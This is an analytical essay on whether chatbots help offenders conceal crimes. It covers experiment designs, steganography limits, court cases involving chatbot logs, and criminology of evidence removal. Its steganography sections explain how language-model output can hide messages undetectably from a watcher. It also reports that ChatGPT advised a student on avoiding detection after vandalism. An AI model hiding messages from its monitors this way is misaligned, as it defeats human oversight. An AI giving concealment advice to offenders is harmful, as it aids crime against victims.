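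Before starting, participants would list the records they thought the employee's action had left. The researchers would have logged everything, so they could measure knowledge of traces separately from skill in using the software. If a chatbot made the lists more complete and more people succeeded as a result, the first view would be right about how chatbots help. If the lists stayed short and people only made fewer errors running the software, the second view would explain the result better.

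Independent examiners would then receive the computers, mixed with others on which nobody had hidden anything. They wouldn't know who had used AI. Unlike the students who examined the Erlangen forgeries, they wouldn't know what share of the computers to suspect either. Each examiner would have a fixed number of hours, as in a busy police unit, and would report what had happened, whether anyone had tried to hide it and how sure they were. The untouched computers would show how often the examiners raised false alarms.

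Every participant would do a second case to test the argument about feedback. Half would first learn whether the examiner had solved their first case, but not which records had exposed them. If missing feedback holds novices back, that half should improve more than the other. They should also become less overconfident, which the researchers could measure by asking everyone to estimate their chance of success before hearing the result.

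The experiment could also measure how many people try to hide evidence. Participants could choose to leave the computer alone. They might earn a bonus if the examiner failed to solve the case and lose part of their payment if the examiner noticed an attempt at concealment. If access to a chatbot led many more participants to try but left most of them worse off, the result would match the second view's prediction. Small payments can't reproduce the fear of prison, so the number who tried would be at best a rough guide to how many would try after a real crime.

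Such a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 per group. Three groups of 100 novices, plus 300 untouched computers, would require 600 examinations. At eight hours each, that is 4,800 hours, or nearly three years of work for one examiner. Researchers could detect smaller differences with fewer people if they counted surviving traces as well as solved cases.

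The researchers would have to balance safety against realism when choosing the software. If they used an invented door-lock program, participants would learn nothing they could use elsewhere, but the chatbot's training data wouldn't cover it, so the trial would understate how much the chatbot helps on common systems. A better choice might be an ordinary system with a few invented programs added. The researchers could publish success rates for each group and share the list of surviving records only with forensic examiners, who could use it to improve their work.

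## Is hiding messages limited by skill in the same way?

The prediction covers hiding messages as well as removing traces. Programs that hide a message in a photograph have been free online for at least 25 years, and running one takes little training. If a lack of training stops people, as the first view supposes, chatbots should make messages easier to hide, much as they make files easier to wipe. But there is also a statistical limit on how much anyone, including an expert, can hide before somebody notices.

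### Two prisoners and a warden

Researchers usually explain steganography with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter they exchange. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the warden will block the exchange and punish the prisoners if anything looks suspicious.

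Encryption doesn't solve their problem. The warden can't read a page of scrambled characters, but can see that it looks odd and refuse to deliver it. The prisoners need a letter that seems to be about the weather and also carries the plan. Researchers generally assume that the warden knows how the hiding method works and lacks only a secret key the prisoners agreed on beforehand. If the method itself had to stay secret, it would fail for everyone as soon as one person described it.

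In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a method keeps the warden from noticing:

D(P_cover || P_stego) ≤ ε

P_cover is the probability of each possible letter or picture x when nobody is hiding anything, and P_stego is its probability when it carries a hidden message. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum, over every x, of P_cover(x) × log₂(P_cover(x) / P_stego(x)). If the two sets are identical, D is zero and the warden can do no better than guess. The small number ε is the largest D the prisoners will accept. If the warden never accuses an innocent person, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2 to the power −ε.

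As an invented example, suppose that 52% of the brightness values in an ordinary photograph are even, and that hiding a message in them lowers this to 50% without changing how the photograph looks to the sender. The warden learns almost nothing from one value, since the divergence is only 0.00115 bits. But if the values are independent, their divergences add up. Over 1,000 values the total is 1.15 bits, and a warden who never accuses the innocent must still miss at least 45% of hidden messages. Over 10,000 values the total is 11.5 bits, and that minimum falls to 0.03%.

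### The square root law

A careful sender would change only some of the values. But under the square root law, for any method that doesn't match the cover's statistics perfectly, the amount the sender can hide at a given risk grows only with the square root of the amount of cover. With 100 times as much cover, they can hide only 10 times as much.

The reason is that if the sender changes *m* of *n* values, the distortion the warden looks for grows with *m*, while the random variation that might disguise it grows only with √*n*. The risk of detection therefore depends on *m*/√*n*, so *m* can grow no faster than √*n* without increasing that risk.

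In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and colleagues tested the law with three ways of hiding data in images and four detectors, and the results fitted it closely. Filler, Ker and Fridrich then proved it in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), but only for covers simpler than real photographs, in which each element depends only on the one before it, and for a sender whose changes are independent of one another. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) treats the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more sceptical, because the proofs rest on restrictive assumptions and some other models let the hidden amount grow in direct proportion to the cover.

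The law also applies to a series of pictures. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender with an imperfect method must keep the total hidden in *n* images proportional to √*n* to avoid near-certain detection. Someone who hides the same amount in one picture every week will have hidden 100 times as much after 100 weeks, but the safe total will have grown only tenfold. A warden who keeps all the pictures will eventually have enough evidence to detect the sender, even if no single picture is enough.

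A novice using an easy program will have trouble staying within this limit. The program may accept any message that fits, which can be far more than is safe. The novice can't work out a safe amount from the law alone, because it gives only relative amounts, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) points out. The safe amount also depends on the picture. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform image is much less secure than one with a lot of texture.

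Skill still matters, because a better method raises the safe amount for every cover. If an expert can hide ten times as much as a novice in the same photographs, the novice would need 100 times as many photographs to match the expert. A chatbot that steered the novice to the expert's method would therefore help a great deal. But the safe amount would still grow only with the square root of the number of photographs, so both of them would still have trouble hiding large amounts of data.

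### A search of two million pictures

Early in 2001, news reports claimed that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures posted online, including on auction sites, but gave no details that anyone could check. Provos and Honeyman (2001) searched for such messages in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*. They downloaded more than two million pictures linked to eBay auctions and ran a detector for the kind of evening-out described in the example above.

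The detector flagged about 17,000 pictures and attributed 15,000 of them to one message-hiding program. A cluster of 60 computers then tried dictionary words as passwords on those 15,000. It opened the test messages that the researchers had planted, but no real ones. The researchers later searched a million pictures from online discussion groups and found no hidden messages there either.

Provos and Honeyman thought the most likely explanation was that nobody used steganography on the internet to any significant extent. But their search could have missed many hidden messages. The detector covered only three programs. In trials it missed about 2% of the messages hidden with one of them, 15% to 60% with another and about 60% with the third, and short messages were the hardest to find. It could not detect messages hidden with a newer version of one program. Guessing dictionary words also opens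 only messages with weak passwords, and in a study they cite, nearly 25% of passwords were weak enough.

These figures give a rough idea of what the search could rule out. The detector caught 40% to 85% of messages hidden with the program it named most often. If a quarter of those had weak passwords, the search would have opened between 10% and 21% of all messages hidden with that program. Even at 10%, the search would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one if the two million pictures had contained 29 such messages. Such messages were therefore probably rarer than one in 69,000 pictures. But people who take the trouble to hide a message may also choose better passwords. If only 2.5% of them chose weak ones, the pictures would have had to contain almost 300 messages to give the search the same 95% chance at the lower detection rate.

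False alarms make this kind of search difficult. Suppose one picture in 100,000 carries a message, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among two million pictures, it will flag 16 that carry messages and about 20,000 that don't. The same detector is much more useful on a suspect's laptop. If 10 of the 1,000 pictures there carry messages, it will flag 8 of them and about 10 others, which is few enough for an examiner to inspect closely.

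Steganography programs can leave traces in the pictures as well as on the computer. Provos and Honeyman found that the way a picture is distorted depends on the program, so a detector can sometimes identify which program was used. Uninstalling the program doesn't remove the traces from pictures the user has already sent.

### Evidence from casework

Nobody seems to know how often steganography turns up in criminal cases. Courts and police laboratories don't seem to have published counts, and few of the papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed deal with steganography. *StegoAppDB* (2019), a paper on a collection of test images for forensic researchers, reports no published study of how many people use steganography. It also mentions no existing software for finding hidden messages in pictures from a suspect's phone, and three standard detection packages were unreliable on recent methods.

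The lack of known cases could mean that hardly anyone uses steganography, that investigators rarely look for it, or that people use it well enough to avoid detection. Rare use is plausible because most offenders don't need to hide that they are in contact with someone. Their messaging apps already encrypt what they write, and an encrypted message attracts little attention when millions of people send them. Steganography is worth the effort mainly for people who must hide the contact itself, including dissidents in countries that block encrypted traffic.

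People can also hide data on their own disk from an examiner, without sending it to anyone. Schwietert and Hilgert (2025), in *Data hiding in file systems*, reviewed 24 publications from the previous twenty years on ways to store data in parts of a disk that ordinary programs ignore. They found very few publicly available tools that were trustworthy and did what they promised. The only one that stood out came from an academic research project. Developers had stopped maintaining several of the others or had written them for file systems that are now outdated.

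Even when the tool works, some methods hide data where ordinary use of the computer can overwrite it. Some modern file systems also keep checksums, which are numbers calculated from stored data that no longer match if someone changes the data. Schwietert and Hilgert released the first public set of example disks with hidden data so that other researchers can test detection software.

This partly supports the first view. Programmers packaged wiping for ordinary users long ago, but much of the research on hiding data never became software a novice could rely on. A coding agent could have a larger effect on hiding data than on wiping it, because it could turn a published description into a working program. The examiner's software can improve too. Garfinkel wrote in 2007 that tools programmed with the normal layout of a disk can report anything unusual, and gave the example of a hiding method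 that worked against one forensic toolkit but not against its updated successor.

### When a language model writes the cover

The square root law matters for photographs because nobody knows their exact statistics. *Information Forensics and Security* explains that perfect security requires the sender to know the probabilities of the cover, which nobody fully knows for digital media. But a language model writes text by calculating a probability for every possible next word and choosing one at random, so the sender can know the probabilities exactly.

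Suppose the model gives each of two words a 50% chance of coming next. The sender picks one word if the next digit of the encrypted message is 0 and the other if it is 1. Because encrypted digits look random, each word still appears half the time, so the divergence from the model's ordinary output is zero. A receiver with the same model can calculate the same probabilities and recover the digits. The amount the sender can hide grows in proportion to the length of the text.

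Recent advances in hiding messages in text are a serious objection to applying the older results to chatbots. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. They describe a move from altering existing text to generating new text, and from informal claims of security to proofs. Most methods that generate text could use today's large models, but researchers have adapted few of the detectors to them. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since the method in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) hid up to about 1,550 bits a second with GPT-2, a small, old model.

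Until recently these methods were fragile. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which both people need exactly the same model. Fleshman (2026) found in *STEALTH* that sharing a model wasn't enough. Two existing methods recovered every message when the sender and receiver used the same type of graphics processor, but none when they used different types. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and one wrong word can spoil everything after it. Calculating with greater precision solved the problem on the machines tested, but it took far more memory, and a warden who collected enough of the text could detect it.

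Fleshman's own method tolerates such differences. It recovered every message in tests, even when the receiver used a model from another company, and trained detectors couldn't distinguish its text from ordinary model output. Fleshman acknowledges that the method "lowers the bar" for reliable hidden communication.

The two people must still share a secret key, agree in advance on how to prompt the model and on the length of the message, and each run a model whose probabilities they can see. A chatbot's website normally shows only the finished text. This last requirement may become less strict, since Yan and colleagues describe newer methods in which the sender has only limited access to a model.

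The proofs also compare the hidden message with the model's ordinary output, not with human writing. A warden who has read a prisoner's short, misspelt letters for years would notice a fluent one, even if it matched the model's ordinary output perfectly. In Cachin's terms, P_cover should describe what the particular sender normally writes. A current model recognised AI-written text well in the tests by Desai and colleagues, so the difference could be easy to spot where people usually write for themselves.

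Even a perfect method needs a lot of text to hide a lot of data. The table below assumes, for illustration, that one photograph can safely hold a 30-character note and that each word from a language model can carry two bits.

| What the sender hides | Size in bits | Photographs needed under the square root law | Words of generated text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-character note | 240 | 1 | 120 |
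| A 3,000-character letter | 24,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| A 2-megabyte photograph | 16 million | 4.4 billion | 8 million |

A model makes the letter feasible for someone who can plausibly publish 12,000 words. Neither approach is practical for hiding a collection of illegal images or a stolen customer database. But a note that gives a time and place is small enough for both, so the statistical limit does little to help investigators detect short messages.

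### What a chatbot changes

A novice's simplest option is to ask a chatbot for an innocent-looking letter with a message inside. This takes no skill, but the message is safe only while nobody guesses the pattern, so it has none of the guarantees described above. Provos and Honeyman retell the story of a Roman general who tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head and waited for the hair to grow back. Once guards know the trick, they can find such messages by shaving the head of everyone who passes. If many people ask the same chatbot to hide messages this way, its usual patterns may become known too.

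A chatbot can do more by explaining an existing program or pointing out that a message is too long for its cover. An agent could also install a model, create a key and run the software, which are ordinary programming tasks. The expertise now needed to use generated cover text may not be much of a barrier for long, given how well an agent did in RAND's hacking tests. Hiding messages supports the first view more strongly than wiping does, because the software was harder to use to begin with.

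But unlike someone wiping a laptop, the sender needs another person's help. The receiver must have the same key and compatible software, and must know which text to read. If the sender and receiver each independently have a 90% chance of avoiding a revealing mistake, the chance that both avoid one is 81%. The receiver may also confess, or lose a phone with the key on it.

Hiding messages also depends on preparation. The office employee and the friend with the unauthorised door card could agree on a key before they do anything wrong. But if they have already discussed the card in ordinary text messages, hiding later messages won't remove those. An agent can set up the software in minutes, but it can't make two people start using it before they think they need it.

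People who hide messages get only partly better feedback than people who delete traces. The receiver can tell the sender whether the message was readable, so they can correct technical mistakes, but neither can know whether a warden noticed something odd and decided to keep watching.

Chatbots and agents will probably make it easier for two people who plan ahead to hide short messages. That could matter a great deal for spies or organised criminals under surveillance. It would have much less effect on how many ordinary crimes people conceal, because most offenders can already use an encrypted messaging app and have little reason to try anything harder.

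## How much of the evidence can an offender reach?

Someone who hides a message relies on the person who receives it, and someone who removes traces also depends on other people, because companies, witnesses and cameras may hold records of the same act. A chatbot can only help offenders remove evidence they can reach, and even years of forensic training wouldn't let them delete a photograph on a stranger's phone. The first view therefore works best when the evidence that matters is on the offender's own devices.

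Researchers have mostly studied evidence that offenders can reach. Of the 123 anti-forensics papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 62 concern data storage and only 3 concern cloud services. In the tests of wiping software, the tester likewise had the disk, memory card or computer in hand. This made sense in 2005, when much of the record of what people did on a computer stayed on that computer. Today, companies' servers may also hold copies of a person's messages, photographs and location history.

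Let *d* be the chance that an offender successfully removes or hides the evidence within reach, and *t* the chance that the third-party evidence is too weak to convict them. If the two are independent, concealment succeeds with probability *d* × *t*. Suppose a chatbot raises *d* from 20% to 80%. If almost all the evidence is on the offender's laptop and *t* is 90%, the chance of success rises from 18% to 72%. If there is also evidence from cameras and witnesses, and *t* is 25%, it rises from 5% to 20%. The chatbot quadruples the chance of success in both cases, but in the second case most offenders still fail, and even perfect advice couldn't raise their chances above 25%.

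The two probabilities are often linked, because investigators use evidence on a device to work out where else to look. A phone may contain the name of a correspondent whom the police would never otherwise have questioned. As Wyss and colleagues pointed out about image generators, investigators often need a suspect before they can get a company's records. Someone who wipes a phone may therefore also keep the police from finding evidence that the wipe didn't touch. Delaying investigators can have a similar effect if a shop records over its camera footage before they ask for it.

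### A vandalism case in Missouri

Early on August 28, 2025, a student damaged 17 vehicles in a parking lot at Missouri State University. According to the radio station 97X's summary of court records, people shared photographs of the suspect around campus, and a witness identified the student. The student had told the witness that he smashed a windshield while walking home. When police questioned him a month later, he denied involvement. Police took his phone and his shoes, and matched the shoes to prints on several of the vehicles.

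Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* (2025) quotes a local report of the probable cause statement, which sets out the police's grounds for the charge. Data from the student's phone placed it near the lot at 2:49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4:04. At about 3:47, some ten minutes after the damage ended, he opened ChatGPT, described smashing cars and asked whether he could go to jail. According to The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT*, he also wrote that he didn't think there was "any way they could know my face".

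Police said in their statement that ChatGPT had urged the student to seek help. A 30-page log of the conversation became public in 2026, and Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that the chatbot had also advised him on how to avoid detection. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and the court sentenced him to five years of probation and 200 hours of community service.

An untrained person asked a chatbot for help getting away with a crime and received it within minutes, but he was still convicted. The police already had a witness and photographs, and they found the conversation only after he handed over his phone and its password, so the chat didn't lead them to him. Wiping the phone that night would have destroyed a damaging account in his own words, but the witness, the photographs and the prints on other people's cars would have remained.

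The case is therefore good evidence that much of what convicts people can be out of their reach. The chat is a less clear example because the police read it on the student's own phone, where he could have deleted it, though a company may well have held another copy.

### Chatbot conversations in US courts

In August 2026, *The Washington Post* reported finding chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over the previous two years, some of them civil suits. TechSpot's summary of the review, *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), notes that the real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

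What users tell a chatbot has less legal protection than what they tell a lawyer. Federal judge Rakoff's (2026) decision in *United States v. Heppner* appeared to be the first in the US on this question. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a businessman, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that the government had no right to read them.

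Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the exchanges failed at least two parts of this test. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose users' conversations to third parties, including government authorities. Whether the exchanges were for the purpose of legal advice was less clear, but Heppner had used Claude without instructions from his lawyers. For the same reason, Rakoff rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged either.

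According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a law firm analysis, commentators went too far in concluding that any use of AI in a legal matter waives privilege. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court went the other way on work product and protected material prepared with AI.

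These exceptions would rarely help someone who asked how to destroy evidence. Even a conversation with a human lawyer loses its protection in US courts if the client sought help to commit or cover up a crime. The lack of privilege matters more to people like Heppner, who was preparing a defence, than to someone who wants to clear a laptop before the police arrive.

In both the Missouri case and Heppner's, investigators took the conversations from the suspect's property, but they can also ask the provider for them. Rakoff quotes another court's observation that an AI platform keeps users' conversations "in the normal course of its business", so someone who deletes a chat from a phone may leave a copy with the provider. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Rakoff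 cites an estimate of more than 800 million weekly users for what is evidently ChatGPT, so the disclosures covered only about one account in ten million.

### When a provider contacts the police

Providers sometimes contact law enforcement without a request. In 2026, a man in Florida repeatedly described to ChatGPT how he would harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police, who identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, including two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had boasted about.

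OpenAI uses software to flag conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and staff can then review them. According to TechSpot, the company may contact the police if reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company hasn't published how often it does so, and it doesn't always report serious cases. Families of people shot in an attack in British Columbia sued OpenAI for not telling the authorities about plans the attacker had shared with ChatGPT months earlier.

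A request for help with concealment would seldom meet OpenAI's standard for reporting a user. Someone who asks how to erase a browser history after a fraud poses no imminent danger, and most people who ask the same question have done nothing wrong. Provider reports may prevent some violence, but they give investigators little help with offenders who use chatbots only to remove traces. The provider's records of those chats are useful mainly when the police already have a suspect and a reason to request them.

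### Who is missing from the court cases

Every offender in these 12 cases was caught. Suppose 1,000 offenders ask a chatbot how to conceal a crime, and the advice works for 900. Courts and newspapers will see only some of the other 100, and in many of those cases the chat will look like a foolish mistake. If the advice worked for only 100, more cases would be reported, but each would look much the same. Without knowing how many offenders asked, we can't use the 12 cases to estimate *p*, the share of attempts that succeed.

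An offender can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a home computer. No company then logs the conversation or reviews it for danger. This is the most serious objection to treating chat records as a lasting check on concealment. The objection is stronger if people increasingly share models that run on their own machines, as Schneier on Security argued they will when discussing restrictions on hacking.

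But someone has to set the model up beforehand. The Missouri student had been drinking and opened the chatbot on his phone about ten minutes after the damage ended. A person in that state is unlikely to install a model first, though this may change if phones come with capable models that run without a connection. Running a model at home also moves the evidence to the offender's computer, which may now hold both the model and the conversation. The offender can reach both, but has to remove them too and might miss something.

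Local models do not affect the rest of the third-party evidence. With *t* at 25%, an offender who leaves no chat record still has at most a 25% chance of success, unless the chat helped make the other evidence convincing. A local model therefore helps an offender most in crimes that leave little other evidence.

### The legal cost of destroying evidence

Destroying evidence can bring its own legal trouble, which the first view's cost model represents as the expected penalty. A group of real estate companies sued Jacob Citrin, the user of the secure file eraser, over a laptop they had lent him for work. The companies, which had no copies of the data, said that Citrin decided to leave and compete with them, and erased everything on the laptop before returning it, including data that would have revealed earlier misconduct.

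Posner (2006), in *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin*, had to decide whether erasing files on a laptop could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by transmitting a program or command. Citrin argued that erasing a file isn't a "transmission". Posner agreed that counting every press of a delete key might stretch the law too far. But Citrin had loaded a secure-erasure program onto the laptop, and Posner held that this was a transmission, whether the program came from the internet or from a disk.

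Under this reasoning, the more effective method carried the greater legal risk. Ordinary deletion would have left the files recoverable and might not have broken this law, but Citrin's use of a program that made them unrecoverable fell within it.

FordHarrison's *Employers May Have a Remedy Under Federal Law Against Ex-Employees* explains that the court sent the case back to the lower court without finding Citrin liable. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Deleting data violates law* (2006) went further than the court did, summarising the decision as a plain yes to whether such erasure breaks the law. The decision rested on the idea that Citrin's disloyalty had ended his authority to use the laptop. Courts may be less willing to follow that reasoning today, because the Supreme Court read another part of the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

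Obstruction law applies more widely. Under a federal statute from 2002, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, a person who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record in order to impede a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. This is true even if the investigation has not started and the attempt misleads no one. The law also covers false entries, so an offender gains no legal protection by forging a record instead of erasing it. Ordinary state crimes such as the Missouri vandalism usually fall outside it, but states have their own laws against tampering with evidence.

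Prosecutors must prove intent, which is often the difficult part. People wipe computers for many innocent reasons, and a chat can show what the user was thinking when a tool mark can't. If the office employee from the door-lock example asks a chatbot how to remove an entry before the security team sees it, the question shows the purpose of the deletion that follows. A chatbot may make concealment easier but also supply the missing proof that the concealment was a crime.

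In civil cases, someone who destroys evidence may face consequences before any criminal trial. Thurman (2007), in *Digital Case Notes*, discussed Citrin's case and another dispute between an employer and a former employee, and suggested that the penalties for destroying digital evidence were perhaps becoming more serious.

A separate charge for destroying evidence doesn't deter people who don't know about it. Someone panicking about an investigation probably weighs the effort of wiping a laptop against the danger of leaving it alone, without thinking about the extra charge. If so, the law will do more to increase the punishment for failed attempts than to reduce the number of attempts.

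### Do precautions help real offenders?

Criminologists have studied a similar question about physical evidence, using the term "forensic awareness" for an offender's efforts to avoid leaving it. Most of the studies concern sexual offences and homicide, so their results may not apply to a wiped laptop. But unlike the tests of wiping software, the studies cover people who committed real crimes and had reason to fear arrest.

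Beauregard and Bouchard (2010), in *Cleaning Up Your Act*, examined 222 rapes by offenders imprisoned in Canada. The offenders took precautions inconsistently. They put most of their effort into hiding who they were and neglected DNA. They took fewer precautions when they were under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and more when they had selected a target. Because all of them were in prison, the study can't show whether precautions work.

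*No body, no crime?* (Beauregard and Martineau, 2014) dealt with part of this problem by comparing 250 solved sexual homicides with 100 unsolved ones, allowing for some characteristics of the victims. Precautions didn't seem to improve an offender's chance of avoiding detection, although some other behaviour at the scene delayed the discovery of the victim. In an interview for Simon Fraser University's *Dr. Eric Beauregard appointed Associate Editor*, Beauregard said that many of the offenders hadn't tried to clean up, and that some who escaped detection were simply lucky.

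Later studies have reached different conclusions. *Rapists' behaviors to avoid police detection* (Chopin, Beauregard and colleagues, 2019) concluded that strategies for avoiding detection don't always work and can be counterproductive. But *How to get away with (sexual) murder?* (Chopin and Beauregard, 2024), which used an international database of sexual homicides, found that forensic awareness made cases harder to solve.

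The conflict may arise partly because researchers can observe precautions more easily in solved cases than in unsolved ones. Suppose offenders took precautions in 40% of unsolved cases and 30% of solved ones, so that precautions really were associated with escaping detection. Suppose also that confessions and seized belongings reveal every precaution in the solved cases. In the unsolved cases, researchers have only the crime scene, and half of the precautions worked so well that they left no sign. Researchers would then find precautions in 20% of unsolved cases and 30% of solved ones, and taking precautions would appear to increase an offender's chance of being caught. Any study of wiped computers would have the same problem, since a computer from which a few records were perfectly wiped can look like one on which nothing happened.

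Expertise can distort the comparison in the other direction. Chopin, Paquette and Beauregard studied 1,551 cases in *Is there an "expert" stranger rapist?* and found that offenders whose behaviour suggested expertise were more likely to take precautions. If experts also choose situations where arrest is less likely, precautions will appear more effective than they are. A chatbot could give a novice the precautions without the rest of the expert's judgement.

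Offenders can't control many of the other factors that affect whether police solve a homicide. McKinley and Ferguson (2021) list police training, management, budgets and the actions of bystanders, and propose adding offenders' efforts to avoid detection. On the evidence so far, those efforts matter in some cases, but we can't assume that more knowledge of forensics reliably leads to fewer arrests.

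A closer comparison with chatbots is the television series *CSI*, which began in 2000 and raised fears that crime dramas would teach criminals to cover their tracks. *The CSI effect* (2017), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reports four tests of this idea. Psychologists compared detection rates before and after the series started, interviewed 24 convicted criminals, and asked volunteers to remove the traces of a mock crime, first in a staged scene and then with a doll's house. Overall, they found no link between watching such programmes and successfully concealing a crime.

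The result is only modest evidence against the first view, because crime dramas tell everyone the same things, most of which have nothing to do with a particular viewer's situation, while a chatbot can answer questions about one person's circumstances. In the doll's house test, better-educated people did better, and those in technical jobs seemed to have an advantage. Ability apparently helped people remove traces, even though they didn't get it from television. It would take a randomised trial to establish whether they can get it from a chatbot.

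### Do investigators gain as much as offenders?

Language models can also save investigators work. The forensics results from Hack The Box's contest and the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues suggest that models can help with parts of an investigation. But neither measured how many hours a model would save an examiner on a seized computer, or how often it would mislead the examiner.

A small time saving for examiners might be enough to offset a rise in attempts to remove evidence. Suppose a police unit examines 100 computers a year, and each takes 12 hours, or 18 if someone has tried to remove evidence. With 10 such attempts, the unit needs 1,260 hours. If chatbots raise the number of attempts to 40, it needs 1,440 hours. A model that saved examiners 12.5% of their time on every computer would cancel the increase. Even if all 100 owners tried to remove evidence, a 30% saving would be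 enough. Investigators have an advantage here because the model saves them time on every computer, while concealment usually adds work on only some.

But saved hours don't bring back overwritten data, and the balance looks different if we count successful concealments instead of time. Take the second view's example of 20 independent traces, with an examiner who finds half of whatever survives:

| | Examiner finds half of surviving traces | Examiner finds 90% of surviving traces |
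|---|---|---|
| Offender removes each trace with a chance of 80% | 12% of offenders succeed | 2% succeed |
| Offender removes each trace with a chance of 95% | 60% succeed | 40% succeed |

If AI helps only the examiner, the offender's success rate falls from 12% to 2%. If it helps both sides by these amounts, the rate rises from 12% to 40%, because no search can find a trace that no longer exists. With a smaller improvement in removal, the net effect would favor the examiner. The effect of easier analysis therefore depends on whether offenders' attempts mostly waste examiners' time or destroy evidence.

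Investigators also have to check a model's findings. An examiner who testifies that a suspect wiped a computer must be able to show how they know, and a defence lawyer will look for errors. If a model searches a disk in an hour but an expert needs another ten to verify the results, it saves only one hour of a 12-hour examination. Police may also be unable to send seized files to a commercial AI service, which would limit them to models they can run themselves.

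When third parties hold the evidence, only investigators gain an advantage from a model. It can help the police read thousands of messages or compare months of phone records with camera footage, but an offender with the same model still can't delete that evidence. The police must be able to obtain the records, however, and companies may reduce what is available by encrypting customers' data so that even the companies can't read it. This requires no skill from the customer.

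### Case data that would settle the matter

Researchers could use criminal cases to find out how much of this happens in practice, but they would need to start from reported crimes, such as vandalism or theft from an employer, rather than from cases in which police found a chat or a wiped disk. Victims usually report such crimes whether or not anyone gets caught. For every case, solved or not, police would record which evidence they had, who held it, whether it showed signs of removal or forgery, and how many hours the examination took. In solved cases, they would also record the offender's technical background and any use of AI.

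Researchers could then compare crimes whose evidence is normally on the offender's own devices with crimes that cameras, companies or witnesses usually record, before and after chatbots became common. Police methods and budgets change over time for both groups, but if chatbots help offenders conceal crimes, the share that police solve should fall more in the first group. If wiping becomes more common in the files but the share solved changes by the same amount in both groups, more offenders are trying to hide evidence without more of them succeeding.

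The samples would have to be large. If 10% of offenders followed a chatbot's advice and this lowered their chance of arrest from 50% to 20%, the overall share of solved cases would fall only from 50% to 47%. Researchers would need about 4,350 cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, and they would need more cases to compare the two groups of crimes.

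Cases that police solve years later, through a confession or a late witness, would be especially valuable. Researchers could check whether the offenders escaped at first because they had removed evidence without being detected, or because nobody had looked for it.
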